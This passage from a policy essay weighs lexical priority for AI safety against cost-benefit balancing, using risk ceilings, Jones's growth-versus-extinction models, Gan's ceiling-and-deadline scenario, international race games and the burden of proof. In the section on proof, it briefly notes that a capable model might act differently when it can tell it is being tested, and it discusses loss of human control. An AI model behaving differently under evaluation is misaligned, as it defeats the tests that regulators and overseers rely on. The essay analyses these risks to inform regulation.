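The second assumption matters especially for AI. At the official value of a life, even the death of everyone alive has a finite cost. If only people now alive count, no larger death toll is possible, so the expected cost of deaths is finite too. Weitzman's result therefore gives a reason to distrust precise calculations and to spend heavily on precautions, but it does not show that a legislature should ignore what those precautions cost.

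### Rules that resist pressure

Amy Sinden, the legal scholar who reads the Supreme Court's decisions on cost narrowly, made a political argument for absolute rules in *In Defense of Absolutes* (2005). Industries usually have more money and are better organised than the scattered members of the public they harm, and they can use that advantage to influence officials who apply an open-ended test. An absolute rule counters that advantage, much as constitutional rights protect individuals from a powerful government. She concludes that such rules can produce better results in practice, even if weighing costs against benefits would work well in a world where everyone had equal influence.

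AI fits these premises fairly well. A few companies build the most powerful models. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could win approval by persuading an assessor to raise the forecast of a model's benefits, and few outsiders would notice.

But a rule that binds officials gives companies a reason to pressure legislators instead. Congress exempted the Tellico Dam in a spending bill, and New York's governor got the legislature to drop the RAISE Act's prohibition before it took effect. Sinden could reply that these retreats at least required public votes, which is a real advantage, though it did not save either rule.

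Her argument differs from the others because it treats giving safety priority as a way to help imperfect institutions make good decisions. Someone who thinks safety can be traded against other goods could accept it, just as a person who trusts their own driving can support a speed limit. The argument does not depend on AI threatening extinction, and the main philosophical objection to lexical priority does not defeat it.

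### The price of one in a billion

That objection comes from expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk. Its continuity axiom is that if a person prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C must be exactly as good for them as B. Suppose A is a world where AI has cured most diseases, B is the world as it is, and C is extinction. The axiom implies that at some chance of extinction, perhaps a tiny one, gambling on A is exactly as good as keeping B. Strict lexical priority rules this out, because any added risk of extinction makes the gamble worse than keeping B.

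If two policies differ in their risk of extinction by one in a billion, and the riskier one would cure most cancers, strict priority still requires a government to choose the safer one. With 8 billion people alive, the extra risk equals eight expected deaths, worth about $114 million at the official value of a life, while cancer kills roughly 10 million people a year. Since two policies hardly ever carry exactly the same risk, the government could almost never consider benefits, which is the situation Rawls warned about.

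A defender of strict priority can reject the axiom, since no one is logically required to weigh extinction against other outcomes. But the defender must still accept what the cancer example implies, which is harder than giving up the axiom.

A threshold avoids this absurd result. If the law forbids only risks above 1 in 100,000, a difference of one in a billion usually doesn't change whether an option is allowed, and governments can compare the benefits of all the options below the limit. A threshold still breaks the continuity axiom, because as an option's risk rises, it can go from better than the status quo to forbidden without ever being equally good. This is a smaller problem than the absurd result. The practical difficulty is justifying where to set the limit.

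One way is to look at risks that people already accept. Scher and colleagues argue that the nuclear industry takes stringent precautions against accidents hundreds of times less likely than a 10 per cent risk and millions of times less deadly than extinction. Yet the AI Futures Project, a research group that has proposed ways to slow the leading American developers, suggests a much looser ceiling. Its example, reported in Gan (2026), *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, is a cap of 1 per cent existential risk per company per month. That is about 11 per cent a year, more than 11,000 times the NRC staff's target for a large release of radioactive material from a reactor.

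The group presumably chose such a high number because a stricter one would stop development while rivals continued. If so, cost affected the threshold, as it may when EPA chooses a stopping point for a pollutant with no safe level. A legislature could also set the ceiling by openly weighing costs and benefits, for example by finding the level of risk that no plausible benefit would justify. Sinden's political argument would still support enforcing that ceiling without exceptions, but the legislature could no longer claim to have ignored cost when setting it.

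Any threshold also treats nearly equal risks very differently. A model with a risk of 1 in 99,000 would be illegal however useful it was, while one with a risk of 1 in 101,000 would be allowed even if its benefit were trivial. Speed limits and drinking ages have the same problem, but people accept them because everyone can tell which side of the limit they are on. No one can tell this for an AI model when estimates of its risk differ by a factor of ten or more.

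### When balancing already calls for a halt

Economists who weigh AI's benefits against the risk of extinction sometimes recommend stopping, so a legislature may not need a rule that puts safety ahead of cost to reach that result. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) supposes that AI makes consumption grow by 10 per cent a year but also brings a yearly risk of extinction.

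In the United States a year of life is worth roughly $250,000, about six times annual consumption per person. Each percentage point of yearly extinction risk is therefore equivalent to losing about 6 per cent of consumption. At a risk of 1 per cent a year, growth of 10 per cent justifies the risk. At 2 per cent, the equivalent loss is 12 per cent, and the best choice in the model is to stop at once. The break-even risk is about 1.7 per cent a year. If AI raised growth to 30 per cent, it would be 5 per cent.

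If the risk is low enough to justify starting AI, how long to run it depends on how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer, which economists measure with a coefficient of risk aversion. With a coefficient of 1, people in Jones's model would run AI for 40 years at a risk of 1 per cent a year, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction in return for living standards 55 times higher. With a coefficient of 2, they would stop after four and a half years, accepting a 4 per cent chance of extinction to become 57 per cent richer.

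Jones calls his risk figures "completely made up", and the model reduces growth and danger to a single immediate choice. The model still helps show what the decision depends on. The number of people, present or future, does not affect the decision, because each person gains from growth and loses from extinction. In this model, then, an advocate of a ban cannot change the result just by counting future generations.

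In the model, even unlimited wealth also justifies only a limited risk of extinction. With a coefficient of 2, infinite consumption would raise a person's yearly well-being from 6 units to 7, so they should refuse any one-off extinction risk above 1 in 7. With a coefficient of 3, the limit is 1 in 13. Poorer people would accept more risk, since extra income does more for them, and rich countries that adopted a ban would be making that choice for them.

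In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that companies will develop AI and asks what governments should spend on making it safer. He starts with a 1 per cent chance of extinction over the next decade. He assumes that spending can remove at most half of that risk, and that spending a full year's national income would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 per cent of national income every year for ten years. Because people alive today bear the whole expense, counting as many future people as now exist raises the figure to 29.5 per cent.

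Jones then ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1 per cent of national income, but it was zero in about a third of the simulations, because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it.

Balancing can therefore justify precautions that look extravagant, but it still allows some risk of extinction. After the recommended spending in Jones's main case, a 0.67 per cent chance of extinction remains, or about 54 million expected deaths among 8 billion people. On the utility figures in his earlier paper, people with a coefficient of 2 would accept that risk for a permanent rise in consumption of only about 4 per cent. A ceiling of 1 in 1,000 would forbid the technology, since Jones assumes that no amount of spending could bring the risk below 0.5 per cent. A legislature that wanted a halt in this case would need a priority rule.

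Yet a priority rule can also be weaker than balancing. A company operating at the AI Futures Project's example ceiling of 1 per cent a month would need to produce growth of about 72 per cent a year to pass Jones's test. Livermore and Revesz reached a similar conclusion about air pollution standards.

### Lives lost while waiting

In Jones's models, much more risk is acceptable if AI also helps people live longer. Extra consumption matters less as people get richer, but extra years of life keep their value. Suppose people face a 1 per cent chance of dying each year and discount the future at 1 per cent a year. Halving the death rate would make their remaining lives worth a third more, enough to justify a 25 per cent chance of immediate extinction. In slides from July 2025, Jones gives the same figure for people with a coefficient of 3, who would refuse nearly any comparable gamble for money.

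If delaying advanced AI would lead to more deaths, a rule that puts safety first can't dismiss those deaths as an economic cost. About 60 million people die every year. If advanced AI would eventually halve that number, each year of delay would lead to around 30 million more deaths, or about 0.4 per cent of the world's population. Counting only people now alive, a year's delay would save lives on balance if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than 0.4 percentage points. To reach that threshold, safety researchers would have to remove a twenty-fifth of the danger in that year if the initial risk were 10 per cent, or two-fifths if it were 1 per cent.

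These figures probably exaggerate the harm from waiting. New drugs need trials and factories as well as ideas, and nobody knows whether medicine needs superintelligence. Scher and colleagues would keep existing AI in use and stop only work that leads toward more dangerous systems. But the objection is right to count deaths from delay, since a government deciding on a halt would have to compare them with the deaths a halt might prevent, as the FAA did with child seats.

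A legislature could avoid the comparison by giving extinction priority over ordinary deaths, but it would need to explain why. One possible reason is that extinction also prevents every future life, while a delay in curing disease does not. That reason is strong when the difference in extinction risk is large, but when the difference is very small, it raises the one-in-a-billion problem again.

### Holding a ceiling and a deadline together

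Delaying AI is worthwhile only if researchers use the time to make it safer. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, built a model around the uncertainty over whether they will. In his scenario, the law caps the monthly risk that people permanently lose control of AI. It also requires that no new capability arrive more than 12 months late, because a foreign rival might otherwise take the lead.

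The numbers come from the AI Futures Project's judgments, not measurements. At full speed, developers take 18 months to go from AI that can fully automate software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. The ceiling for three companies together is about 4.9 per cent a month. Without any safety research, the final model would be about 57 times too dangerous, so researchers would have to halve its risk nearly six times.

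If developers gave all their computing power to safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months, and all of them together would take about 17 months. The deadline is 30 months away, but developers also need some of the computing power to build the model. If safety research were less than 57 per cent as productive as the scenario assumes, no law could fulfil both promises.

Under one plan that works at 69 per cent, developers spend the first year entirely on safety. They then repeat the original development path, which takes a smaller share of their computing power because they now have more chips, and put the rest into safety. This cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 per cent to 8 per cent. Customers get no service until the thirtieth month and lose 13 per cent of the value they would have received over five years.

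Gan does not convert the lives and the lost services into a common unit, but at the official value of a life it is hard to imagine a balancing test that would reject this plan. Priority matters when the promise of safety conflicts with the promise to meet the deadline, because a law that put safety first would give up the deadline. At half the assumed productivity, the developers would fall 25 months behind their original schedule, and at a quarter, 52 months. A legislator who gives safety lexical priority has to accept even that delay of more than four years.

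A ceiling on risk can permit a great deal of danger even if developers obey it. If the three companies stayed exactly at the ceiling for 30 months, the chance of catastrophe would reach 77 per cent, slightly more than with no regulation. Gan's plan does much better because the risk stays below the ceiling for most of that time. A limit on total risk over the period would control the danger more directly.

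Slowing down can also increase the risk of catastrophe if safety research achieves nothing, because developers then spend more time operating dangerous models. In that case, a rule limiting developers' research to 7.7 per cent of computing power would raise the chance of catastrophe in the scenario by 5.4 percentage points. A permanent ban avoids this problem if it stops development before the models become dangerous.

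A companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), also uses a lexical ordering but puts cost ahead of safety. The regulator first caps customers' loss of services at 11.5 per cent of what they would have received during the 18 months, then reduces risk as far as that cap allows. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 per cent, or from 25 to 14 per cent if the initial risk is lower.

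### Rivals who do not stop

A national ban may move the dangerous work to another country. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the two countries agreed to pause but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, another developer might catch up in a couple of years. They support a worldwide halt for this reason.

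Suppose American companies would build superintelligence with a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe. Suppose also that if America banned it, a less careful rival would have an 80 per cent chance of building it, and that the rival's system would carry a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe. The ban would then raise the world's risk from 10 to 12 per cent. It would reduce the risk only if the rival's chance of building superintelligence were below two-thirds. A government that puts preventing catastrophe first would have to make this calculation before choosing a ban, even if it ignored every economic benefit.

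Supporters of a ban can reply that a pause might persuade others to join, or that export controls could keep rivals from getting enough chips. Both would lower rivals' chance of success, but how much depends partly on whether other governments think a halt serves their own interests.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, argue that self-interested states might accept a limit on AI. Their preprint, which has not been peer reviewed, compares the value of winning the race with the harm of losing control, and assumes that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues nearly the opposite, that once a race has started, even the prospect of a larger catastrophe would not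 deter the participants.

A simplified game shows how both could be right. Two equally capable countries compete for a prize worth 1, and the loser gets nothing. Any race brings a 15 per cent chance of a catastrophe that does each of them harm of size *C*. If both pause, each has an even chance of winning safely, which is worth 0.5. A country that breaks the pause wins unless there is a catastrophe, so its expected value is 0.85 − 0.15*C*. This is less than 0.5 whenever *C* is above about 2.3, so if both governments think a catastrophe would be more than 2.3 times as bad as winning would be good, neither has a reason to break the pause.

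Now suppose the other country is already racing. Joining gives an even chance of the prize if there is no catastrophe, so its expected value is 0.425 − 0.15*C*. The expected value of staying out is −0.15*C*. The expected loss from catastrophe is the same either way, so the country joins however large *C* is. In this game, pausing together and racing together are both stable, and which one happens depends on what each government expects the other to do.

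Roussel and colleagues describe a situation like this as one of trust, but in their full model, a severe enough catastrophe can lead both states to pause without trust. They also find that racing is most tempting when the two states are nearly equal, and that a pause becomes more attractive when nobody is sure superintelligence is possible. In some cases, the leader pauses while the weaker state keeps racing in the hope of overtaking it.

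They cite open letters and opinion polls as evidence that people increasingly see loss of control as harmful. But these sources show what researchers and voters think. Governments, including Donald Trump's, may value the race differently.

Tan's result depends on the second racer adding nothing to the danger. If two racers neglect safety more than one would, joining the race makes catastrophe more likely, and the harm from catastrophe no longer cancels out of the decision to join. He also assumes that the first country to succeed gains nearly everything, which may overstate the advantage of winning. He notes that Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) found cooperation could be stable when the danger exceeded the advantage of moving first. He attributes the difference to timing, since they model the choice before a race begins and he models a race already under way.

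Tan proposes making developers liable for catastrophes and sharing the winner's gains. Sharing the gains would make losing less frightening and would help even if nobody trusted the estimates of risk. Liability could not be enforced after an extinction, because no court would be left to collect damages. Tan answers that the threat of liability could still discourage unsafe releases, because the failures that might cause extinction could also cause smaller disasters that a company would have to pay for.

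### Who has to prove what

Expert estimates of the danger vary so much that they can support opposite policies. In a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers that Jones cites, the median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question. Scher and colleagues quote estimates of 20 per cent for a catastrophe from Yoshua Bengio and 10 to 25 per cent from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Gan cites estimates of 25 per cent from a forecasting group and 75 per cent from the AI Futures Project. These figures cover different events and periods, so they don't all measure the same risk.

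A person with a coefficient of 3 in Jones's model would refuse any extinction risk above 7.7 per cent, even for unlimited wealth. One of the survey's two medians is above that threshold and the other is below it. A regulator who balanced costs and benefits could therefore defend either accepting or refusing the risk by choosing which version of the survey question to cite.

When neither side can establish the probability of catastrophe, the burden of proof may decide the case whichever rule applies. Suppose scientists cannot rule out either a 1 in 1,000 or a 1 in 10 million chance that the $20 billion model from the earlier example would kill everyone. If the developer must prove that the risk is within the limit, the model fails both the cost-blind ceiling of 1 in 100,000 and the balancing limit of about 1 in 5.7 million, because the developer cannot rule out 1 in 1,000. If the regulator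 must prove that the risk exceeds the limit, the model passes both, because the regulator cannot rule out 1 in 10 million.

American law has placed the burden of proof on both regulators and companies. OSHA must prove that a risk is significant before regulating it. If AI regulators had to do the same for a danger that has never occurred, they probably couldn't impose most limits. Requiring AI developers to prove safety, as applicants for reactor licences must, could amount to a ban.

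Developers can't always meet their burden of proof by testing alone. To show with 95 per cent confidence that something fails less than once in 100,000 trials, a tester needs about 300,000 trials without a failure. For AI, the trials would also have to resemble the situations in which the model might escape human control, and a capable model might behave differently if it could tell it was being tested. Reactor designers can't stage repeated meltdowns either, but they can calculate how pumps and valves fail. Scher and colleagues point out that AI developers cannot explain with any certainty why a model made a particular choice.

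A legislature could divide the burden of proof between the regulator and the developer. The regulator would first have to show a credible way for a model to cause a catastrophe, which would serve the same purpose as Gardiner's fourth condition. The developer would then have to show that its safeguards prevented that catastrophe. As with the EU's ban on antibiotics in animal feed, a merely imaginable disaster would not be enough to stop a useful product, and the company, which has the model and its test records, would have the harder task.

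The burden of proof also affects how much anyone learns about whether safety research works. Gan requires the law's promises to hold at every level of safety productivity that the regulator cannot rule out. If evidence ruled out productivity below the level his scenario assumes, customers would lose at least 4.1 per cent of five years' services under a plan of this kind, instead of at least 13 per cent. Developers would therefore have a strong reason to find out how well their safety research works. If the regulator had to prove the danger instead, developers would often do better not to investigate.
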